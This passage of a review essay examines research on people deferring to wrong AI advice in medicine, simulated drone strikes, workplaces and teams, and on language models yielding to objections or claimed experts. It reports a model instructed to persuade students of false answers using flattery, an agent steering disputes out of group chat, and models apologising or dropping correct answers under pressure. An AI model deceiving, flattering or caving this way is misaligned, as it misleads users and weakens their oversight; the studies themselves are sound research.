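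| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the correct grade less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Less experienced radiologists are presumably less sure of their own reading, so the suggestion sways them more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more senior trainees were much less affected by wrong AI estimates.

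The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every scan, so these figures don't measure how much worse they did than they would have with no AI. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, adds that the system was simulated, that it made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it can't reliably tell us how often that happens.

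In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is automation bias, but the readers had no explicit claim to dispute, so the usual advice to question an AI's statements would have helped them little.

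Wrong advice from a chatbot also misleads doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

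Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed set had errors in only three of its six cases, so if the other three were unaffected, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. Reading a bad recommendation may have an even larger effect, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

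Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that the training did not make them immune to wrong AI advice, but not that it was useless. The trial also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared performance with and without AI advice. Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely. Both effects come from willingness to follow the advice, so a doctor who ignored the AI would avoid the harm but lose the benefit.

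### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can challenge an answer only if they think it might be wrong, and AI advice seems to make that less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong, and gave some participants access to its answers.

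In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with answers recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

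| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2: AI on request | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3: AI on request, reminders of payment | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3: AI on request, reminders of payment | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
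| 4: AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

AI access also made people much more confident. In the second experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average without AI and 76 with it, although those with AI gave far fewer correct answers.

Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for the AI's answer less often than unpaid ones in the second and third experiments. In all three, paid participants with AI got more questions right than unpaid ones with the same advice, so some of them must have had knowledge or doubts that they would not have used without payment. But they still rarely declined to answer, although under these payment rules answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, paid participants with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared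 with about 8 cents for those without it.

Participants did not know how bad the advice was, and someone who expects an AI system to be right 90% of the time should usually give up a hunch about a turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, people can't have been delegating sensibly. The experiments show that people assumed the system was reliable without evidence that it was reliable on this subject. They don't show how people would behave with a system that is usually right, where answering more questions could be an improvement.

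### A robot's opinion on whether to fire

People also defer when a mistake would be grave, at least in a simulation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants control an imaginary armed drone. Participants saw eight images for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again, then fired a missile or withdrew. Each participant did this 12 times. The robot's opinions were random, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

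When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed; online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

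Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the stakes seriously. The robot agreed with them at random, so its agreement was no reason to be more confident. But when it agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, and those who did became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

By the benchmark, a person who is right 70% of the time should switch only if the robot is right more often than that. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale, so switching made sense given their belief, although it was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But twelve trials were too few to show clearly that it was faulty, because a robot that was right 90%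 of the time would still disagree six or more times with about one in five people who are right 70% of the time.

The researchers also asked whether people were deferring to the robot's competence or to its authority. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests they were deferring to its competence. But participants rated the robot after the task, and may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. A participant alone with a robot also had less to fear than a nurse with a consultant, so it is unsurprising that doubt influenced participants more than fear did.

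### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

People may defer too much only until they have seen a system fail. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students and questions about science, logic and probability. Each student answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for whichever answer the researchers assigned, right or wrong. In the first four discussions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

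In the third experiment, the last discussion concerned a question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Some students had learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others had received no feedback. A comparison group saw only a one-line hint from the AI. These are the percentages who gave up their correct answer:

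| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser. Without it, they followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). An earlier experiment without feedback had a similar result, with 89% and 90% switching answers on a question they had been unsure about. Students in that experiment did say that the bad adviser had been wrong somewhat more often than the good one, so some may have had doubts that they did not act on.

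Students had some ability to recognise a false argument. In the first discussion, before the adviser had any record, students who had been very confident about a question switched answers 84% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they had been unsure about, true and false arguments worked equally well. This gives Lange's view some support, since people can use their own evidence where they have any. But this safeguard is weak, because students still accepted a false answer more than half the time even when they had felt sure.

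Students who knew that the adviser had often been wrong could not say whether it had made honest mistakes or followed instructions to mislead them. The researchers had told the model to deceive the students. Ordinary assistants are not supposed to deceive people, so the results probably overstate how persuasive an assistant would be when it is wrong by accident. The lack of feedback is realistic, though, because someone who asks for career or financial advice may not find out for years whether it was good, and may never know whether the adviser was to blame for a bad outcome.

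### Expert labels

An AI system might gain authority just from its label. The best way to test this is to give people identical advice under different labels. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that physicians' problem with wrong AI advice is partly a general problem with wrong advice from any source that seems qualified.

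The effect of the label may depend on the task. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) reports two experiments by Riva and colleagues. In one, 177 people estimated how many dots were in a picture, then saw one estimate about 15% too high and another about 15% too low. The researchers labelled one as human and the other as AI, and reversed the labels for half the participants. People moved towards the "AI" estimate more often, whether it was the high one or the low one. In the other, 102 people judged which of two concepts suited an ambiguous picture, and the "human" suggestion had more influence.

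The style of advice can affect how people rate it more than a label naming its source does. *Trustworthy FinAInce (2026)* describes an experiment that presented the same financial recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, with a correct label, a false label or no label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice (2026)* reports ratings for these three styles. People preferred the planner's style to the AI's on most of ten measures, even without a label. A correct label did not significantly change the gap between those two styles on any measure, and a false label changed it on only one.

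People may therefore judge expertise largely by how advice sounds, which is worrying because language models can easily imitate an expert's style. But these participants rated good advice, and might have reacted differently to advice that was wrong. None of these experiments compares identical answers from an AI system called an expert and one called a general assistant, which are the labels companies are most likely to use.

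### Visible reasoning

Many AI models now produce a *chain of thought*, text that sets out intermediate steps before the final answer, and some products show users the steps or a summary of them. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text makes a model look like a careful human thinker. In their view, the resemblance allows people to see the model as something that could know better than they do, but does not by itself make them defer. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment on users.

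*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability (2026)* collects evidence that visible steps often do not show how the model reached its answer, which makes them more of a problem. When Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models still justified the wrong answers in detail. In other cases, a model made an arithmetic error in its steps and later used the correct number without mentioning the change. A user who checks the steps may therefore be checking a plausible explanation that does not match how the model reached its answer.

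The best evidence that reasons increase deference comes from Jones and colleagues. Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a discussion with the AI, compared with 17% after a bare hint. The discussion also let students ask questions and let the model answer their objections, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

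People also seem to care about reasons for their own sake. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. People most often chose the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 33% if choices had been evenly split. This may reflect a healthy wish to hear a good argument for the other side, but it could also make people easier to mislead. The experiment measured which adviser people wanted to ask, not whether they took its advice.

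### Tone and manner

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance (2026)* describes an experiment on financial questions in which people who considered themselves experts accepted more of an AI's advice if it sometimes declined to answer. Among the other participants, the estimated effect was the opposite. Novices may take a refusal as a sign of incompetence, while experts may take it as a sign that the system knows its limits. If so, developers who want to please beginners have a reason to make a system sound more certain than it should.

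General warnings do not seem to be enough to stop people from following bad advice. Holbrook's robot introduced itself as fallible, and Jones and colleagues warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Many people in both studies still followed bad advice. Neither study had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may have had some effect.

Experiments on the effect of a human-like manner have produced conflicting results. In Holbrook's online experiment, people changed their minds 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed, 69% when a talking machine with no human features did, and 65% when a machine gave its opinion only as text. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the humanoid was in the room or on a screen. Conversation therefore seems to make a machine slightly more persuasive, while a human shape seems to have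 almost no effect.

Georgia Tech describes experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni whose results went in the opposite direction. In a trivia task, the more human-like people found an AI agent, the less they changed their answers to match it. People also followed a robotic voice more than a human-like one on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people see machines as more objective, and human-like traits may weaken that impression. The effects in Holbrook's study were so small that the two sets of results may not conflict much. Both suggest that making an AI system less friendly is an unreliable way to stop people from deferring to it.

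### When people ignore good advice

Experiments in which the AI is nearly always wrong can detect only the mistake of trusting it too much. A participant who ignored the AI completely would do very well in them, but would do badly with a system that is usually right. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for trusting a computer less than one should, and some use *algorithm appreciation* for the opposite tendency. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research that found each in different circumstances.

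Doctors may have scored much lower than they could have by ignoring an AI system in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with only ordinary reference sources and others with GPT-4 as well. The typical score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians could have gained much more than two points by adopting its answers.

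The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, out of algorithm aversion or overconfidence. They may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and so got worse answers than it could have given. In the Pakistani trial, doctors had ready-made recommendations to consult, and errors in those recommendations did lower their scores, so how advice reaches people could matter as much as their attitude to AI.

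Aversion is easier to find when the question is about values. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned the robot's right to a moral opinion, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some who agreed with its advice said they had their own reasons, such as saving more lives. These are participants' own accounts, and the robot may have influenced them more than they realised or wanted to admit. Still, the accounts fit the finding that people followed an AI boss's charitable suggestions less than a human boss's.

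On factual questions, people often prefer an AI's answers to another person's. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, students accepted a language model's answer 83% of the time and another student's 65%. The human advisers were fellow participants with no special knowledge, so the result does not show that people trust AI more than they trust experts. The model's arguments may also have been better.

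People are more willing to consult an AI than to let it decide for them. When Park and colleagues asked people to imagine new tasks, they rejected all three AI advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices where the adviser would act on their behalf and they would have no chance to step in. Yet the radiologists, the drone operators and the students were all free to overrule the AI's wrong advice, and often did not.

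## Studies of teams and workplaces that use AI

Contradicting an AI system at work can be risky because other people often care whether its advice is followed. A manager may have chosen the system, a hospital may require staff to follow its alerts, and colleagues may regard anyone who questions it as resistant to technology. In most experiments with AI advisers, by contrast, only the participant cares whether they take the advice.

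### Smaller bonuses for overriding an AI

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, who study company operations, ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants acted as workers and others as managers who set the workers' bonuses. The workers had a simple diagnostic decision to make and some relevant knowledge of their own. An AI system recommended an answer, which they could accept or override. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, managers could see all the recommendations in some versions of the experiment, and only one or none in others.

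Managers paid smaller bonuses to workers who departed from the AI's advice, even when the workers' own judgement led to a better result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024), a summary of a seminar by Kremer, reports that the managers knew these overrides tended to be in the managers' interest. The workers then made too little use of their own knowledge.

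The researchers began with the theory that managers press workers to follow an algorithm but keep the option of blaming them if the decision turns out badly. A worker then has reason to follow the advice both because it may be right and because following it gives some protection from blame if it is wrong. Hofling's nurses also feared a superior's annoyance, but their superior had given the wrong order himself, whereas in this experiment a machine gave the wrong advice and a person imposed the punishment.

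Neither the press release nor the seminar summary says how much smaller the bonuses were, so they show the direction of the pressure but not its strength. The press release describes decisions as getting worse under AI, whereas the summary says only that workers' caution limits what organisations can gain from it. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes these penalties as happening in "many organisations", which a laboratory experiment can't show. In real workplaces, managers may know from years of experience whose overrides to trust, and workers may have much more to lose than a bonus.

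### How a penalty changes the decision

The cost-benefit rule for speaking up assumes that the speaker's personal loss, c, is the same whether the speaker turns out right or wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, drops that assumption for people who decide with the help of an algorithm. In its model, the decision-maker suffers an extra loss if they go against the algorithm's recommendation and turn out to be wrong. The employer does not share this loss but otherwise wants the same things as the decision-maker.

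A simple version shows how this works. Let p be the chance, in the worker's view, that the AI is wrong. Following wrong advice costs f, overriding correct advice costs o, and d is the extra loss for a mistaken override. The worker should override if

p × f > (1 − p) × (o + d)

which means that p must exceed (o + d) / (f + o + d). If both mistakes cost 1 and there is no extra loss, the threshold is 0.5, so the worker overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. An extra loss of 1 raises the threshold to 0.67, and an extra loss of 3 raises it to 0.8. A worker who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong would then follow it anyway. In cases like this, the employer gets the wrong answer 60% of the time, when the worker's own judgement would have been wrong only 40% of the time.

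The managers in Kremer and colleagues' research were harsher than this model assumes, because they also penalised successful overrides. If every override costs the worker k, and both mistakes still cost 1, the threshold becomes (1 + k) / 2. When k is 1, even a worker who is certain that the AI is wrong gains nothing by overriding it. A penalty only for failed overrides would not deter that worker. The managers may have penalised overrides in both ways, since *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research, reports that penalties were especially likely when the decision ended badly.

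The pressure could also lead people to override AI too often. In an office where relying on AI looks lazy, the extra loss would fall on people who followed the AI and turned out wrong. The effect of an audience therefore depends on what it thinks of AI as well as how much power it has.

### Blame for following

Following a machine may bring less blame than following a person. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. The protection may be weaker for a worker who accepts an AI's recommendation, because the worker still makes the final choice. But officials seem to expect some protection. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy write in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that officials adopt algorithmic aids partly to justify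 difficult decisions.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) suggests why with a hypothetical bank where a loan officer and an AI model have together been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor argues that the model only made recommendations, and the compliance staff cannot find a single decisive act. If the officer had instead overridden the model and approved a borrower who later defaulted, the staff could easily have identified her override as the decisive act. Overrides are easy to trace because they are recorded, but agreement with bad advice may look like ordinary work.

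### Documents from an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI systems names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart, which could change how carefully people check the systems' work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. In the survey, 23% of the managers said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

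About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to join an experiment, and 813 completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool for one group, to an AI employee called ALEX-3 for a second, and to a human employee called Alex for a third.

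Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, but the researchers found differences among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. In the table below, the second figure in each pair is the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of calling it an employee.

| | All managers: AI tool / AI employee | Firms that list AI agents: AI tool / AI employee |
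|---|---|---|
| Errors that managers caught | 41% / 41% | 37% / 30% |
| Flagged items that really were errors | 70% / 68% | 70% / 62% |
| Managers who asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% / 48% | 50% / 72% |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | 59% / 58% | 51% / 42% |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to the AI | 14% / 17% | 19% / 27% |

Wiles and colleagues summarise the result for firms that list AI agents as a 16% fall in error catching and a 44% rise in requests for further review. The 16% is a fall from 0.44 to about 0.37 in F1, an accuracy score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%. Both falls are relative to a low baseline, since managers missed most of the errors even when they thought a tool had written the documents.

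In press coverage, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that managers caught fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had written the document, but does not mention that this happened only in one subgroup. Krass explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the differences in the full sample were too small to be significant.

### Reasons to doubt the subgroup result

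An effect in a subgroup can be real even when the average effect is close to zero. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, the "employee" label lowered the accuracy score by an estimated 0.069, and in the others it raised the score by an estimated 0.015. If 23% of managers belong to the first group, the average effect is 0.77 × 0.015 − 0.23 × 0.069, or about −0.004, which is what Wiles and colleagues found. But chance can produce the same pattern. If a label affects nobody and researchers divide their sample in four unrelated ways, the probability that at least one division shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Testing several outcomes for each division raises that probability further.

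Wiles and colleagues report four such divisions, by organisation chart, manager's use of AI, industry and firm size. They had reason to focus on the first, because a job title for software might seem like empty talk unless a manager's own employer uses such titles. They used the other three to check for other explanations of the result, and none produced the same pattern. The draft describes the outcomes as preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to them in advance, but it does not describe the division by organisation chart that way.

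The label's effect on requests for review differed between the two kinds of organisation by 2.9 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4 times in 1,000. For the accuracy score, the gap was 2.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. The gaps in responsibility were not significant at the 5% level. The increase in requests for review is therefore the result most likely to replicate, although the headlines reported the fall in accuracy.

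If the share of managers with AI agents on the chart was the same in the experiment as in the survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. Estimates from groups this small can vary a lot. In this subgroup, the "human employee" label raised the accuracy score by 0.05 and reduced requests for review by 14 percentage points compared with the "AI tool" label. The researchers had no strong reason to expect the "human employee" label to have a different effect in this subgroup. These changes may mean that managers treat human and AI employees very differently, or they may be mostly noise.

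Managers were also not randomly assigned to these organisations. Where AI agents were on the organisation chart, 43% of respondents were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. The researchers' checks did not include seniority, so the label may have mattered more to junior managers than to people accustomed to AI colleagues.

The descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use as well as in its job title. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had only recently started using it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an assistant that had been there for six months. The human Alex had also been there for six months and did not produce the same drop in accuracy, which counts against this explanation. However, Alex was described as a recent hire and so may have seemed to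 need closer checking.

### Responsibility for a subordinate's mistakes

ALEX-3 was a "direct report", meaning the manager supervised it. Calling it an employee gave it less authority over the manager than a doctor has over a nurse, and managers didn't need courage to correct it. If the label did make managers miss more errors, fear of a superior can't be the reason.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers check a tool's output as if it were their own work, but treat an employee's output as someone else's work, for which that employee is partly responsible. One manager told them that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports that another organisation had named its AI agent Kevin, and staff would ask why Kevin had made a mistake. An employer can retrain or dismiss a human employee who keeps making errors, but it can't discipline Kevin,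 so people still bear the consequences. The researchers call this gap an "accountability wedge".

The increase in requests for review is harder to interpret. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described it to Fortune as "passing the buck". But people also ask for a second look when they challenge a piece of work, and the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they needed help. Those who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. In the comparison group, 98% of managers asked for review when doing so carried no such risk.

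By this standard, many of the extra requests were justified. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, the "employee" label increased the share of managers whose choice matched their performance by about 17 percentage points. This does not prove the managers knew how badly they had done. The label had no significant effect on their confidence in signing off the documents, and a manager who wanted to hand the problem to someone else would have made the same choice as one who recognised that their own review was poor. Even a justified request creates work for a colleague, who may check no more carefully than the manager did.

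### Citing a machine to contradict a colleague

An AI system in a team can also affect whether people challenge each other. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Switzerland, randomly divided into 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing but does not speak or give orders. Everyone in the study had used it for at least six months.

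A trained observer recorded each time someone consulted the ventilator, asked a colleague for information, proposed a new hypothesis or spoke up. Speaking up here meant contradicting what someone was saying or doing, which is closer to a challenge than the broad measures in most surveys. Two doctors separately scored each team's treatment of the patient against a checklist of about 30 items. The researchers then split the teams at the median score into higher and lower performers.

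Both groups spoke up about equally often but differed in when they did so. The researchers compared how often one event directly followed another with how often it would if the order were random. They expressed the result as a z score, which is statistically significant above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| What happened, and what came next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
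| Consulted the AI, then spoke up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then spoke up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulted the AI, then proposed a hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In the better teams, people were unusually likely to contradict someone just after consulting the ventilator. Bienefeld and colleagues had expected this because they think the obstacles to speaking up are mainly social. A nurse who says "the ventilator shows that he isn't getting enough oxygen" risks less embarrassment than one who says "I think you're wrong". In the cost-benefit rule, citing the ventilator would lower c, and it might also raise p because the nurse has a measurement to support the objection.

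A result that is significant in one group but not in the other does not by itself show that the groups differ. A rough test of the difference is to subtract one z score from the other and divide by √2. This gives 3.0 for speaking up after consulting the AI, which suggests a real difference, but only 1.0 for proposing a hypothesis, which does not. The 3.0 is probably too high, because the 9,850 separate events in the analysis came from only 45 teams, and a few talkative teams could have contributed many of them.

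Bienefeld and colleagues call AI agents "catalysts for speaking up", which is more than their evidence supports. They did not compare teams with and without the AI, and skilled teams may be better at noticing when a reading contradicts the current plan. The contrast with human colleagues may also come from the way people talk. Someone who asks a colleague one question often asks another, and the second question counts as the next event, so an objection is less likely to come next. A ventilator doesn't take part in the conversation, so whoever reads it is likely to turn to the team next.

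It is unclear whether the machine needs to be an AI. The labour-ward staff in Taylor and colleagues' simulations also hinted at an obstetrician's mistake by reading out a worrying measurement. The intensive-care study compared the ventilator with colleagues but not with an ordinary heart monitor, which might give staff the same protection when they object. The study also provides little evidence about whether people challenge an AI, because the staff were using the machine's information to challenge each other. If the machine had been wrong, citing it could have made a mistaken objection more persuasive.

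### AI advice and team discussion

People need a reason to disagree, and they often find one while discussing a problem. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments on how algorithmic advice affects such discussions. Teams that received the advice earlier in a prediction task adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together how the available information related to the outcome.

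That trade-off may be worthwhile for a team with a reliable algorithm. But if conditions change and the algorithm starts making mistakes, team members who never worked through the problem may not notice. They would then stay silent because they had no objection to raise, rather than out of fear. Giving the advice later would preserve more of the discussion but, on this evidence, would make decisions worse while the algorithm is still reliable. The experiments measured the quality of decisions and the teams' reasoning, so they don't show how often anyone would have objected to bad advice.

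### An AI agent as a teammate

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an AI agent that a large technology company added to the chats and documents of more than 20 teams. It could answer questions, but it could also act without a request, for example by scheduling a meeting or reporting a software bug that people had mentioned in conversation. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams and deliberately included some who disliked the agent.

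Team Agent often disrupted work because it did not understand a team's unwritten habits. Users disagreed about what it was and how to behave towards it, even though its developers had instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. How far people accepted its independence depended partly on how they thought it would affect their control over their work. They wanted it to earn independence gradually instead of starting with all its powers.

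This differs from the deference that people showed to AI advisers in the laboratory. A participant who meets a system once, with no feedback, can judge it mostly by its apparent competence. Colleagues who work with an agent for months can see its mistakes and discuss them with each other, which should raise p when it is wrong again. The students in Jones and colleagues' study likewise learned to distrust a bad adviser once they found out its answers were wrong.

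Team Agent was also easy to resist. Everyone on a team had to agree before it could join, and members could tag a message or document to hide it from the agent, restrict the agent's access to files, or remove the agent from a chat. A nurse whose hospital requires a response to every sepsis alert has none of these options. The interviewees also worked for the company that built the agent. The researchers who interviewed them had not helped design it and kept the raw interviews from its developers, but some employees may still have softened their criticism.

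When a group chat conversation seemed to be going off course, Team Agent could suggest that the people involved continue it elsewhere. This might spare the team a tedious argument. But a junior employee who keeps questioning a manager's plan can also seem to be derailing a conversation, and moving the exchange out of the group chat would separate them from colleagues who might have agreed. In Milgram's experiments, allies of this kind made refusal easier.

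## Tests of how AI models respond to disagreement and claimed rank

When someone tells an AI model that it is wrong, the model can keep its answer, soften it, drop it or replace it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models did each of these. The models first answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. The researchers then sent scripted objections of different kinds and strengths, such as "That's baseless" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". Each model received 2,310 objections, and the 14 models gave 32,340 replies in all.

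The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. The objections came from templates that did not depend on the model's answer, and about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct. A model that dropped a factual answer was therefore usually dropping a correct one. Requests for advice have no single correct answer, so softening advice after an objection may be reasonable.

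Another AI model sorted the replies into these categories. It agreed with a human expert on 71% of a sample, about as often as two human experts agreed with each other (69%). Much of the disagreement was over whether a claim had been kept or only softened, so the 65% figure is approximate.

### An apology is not a concession

The models were much more agreeable in tone than in substance. In 85% of replies they validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, and they openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 58.7% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. Alnasser and colleagues give the example "I apologize, the capital of the UK is in fact London".

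Apologies became more common as the objections became harsher, rising from 22.5% of replies to mild objections to 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The strong objections contained no better reasons, so the apologies seem to be a response to tone. A model that apologizes but keeps its answer does the opposite of many of Milgram's participants, who protested aloud and then obeyed. A user who mistakes the apology for a correction may think that the model has checked its answer again, while a test that counts only changed answers would record the reply as firm.

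Models differed widely in how often they dropped their original claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about as small as DeepSeek 7B, dropped its claim in only 1.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers classed as a frontier model, kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than average.

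The kind of objection also affected models differently. When a user warned that advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. A single score for how firmly a model holds its position would not show this difference.

The models referred the question to an outside authority, often by recommending a doctor or a lawyer, in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. They did this much less often for politics and religion, where no profession has the same standing. A referral may be good advice, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

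### Claims that come with a title

The objections in that study came from users who claimed no rank. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once normally and once with a confident statement from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option 4% of the time, GPT-4o mini 18%, GPT-4 80% and the very small Qwen 2.5 1.5B 94%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%.

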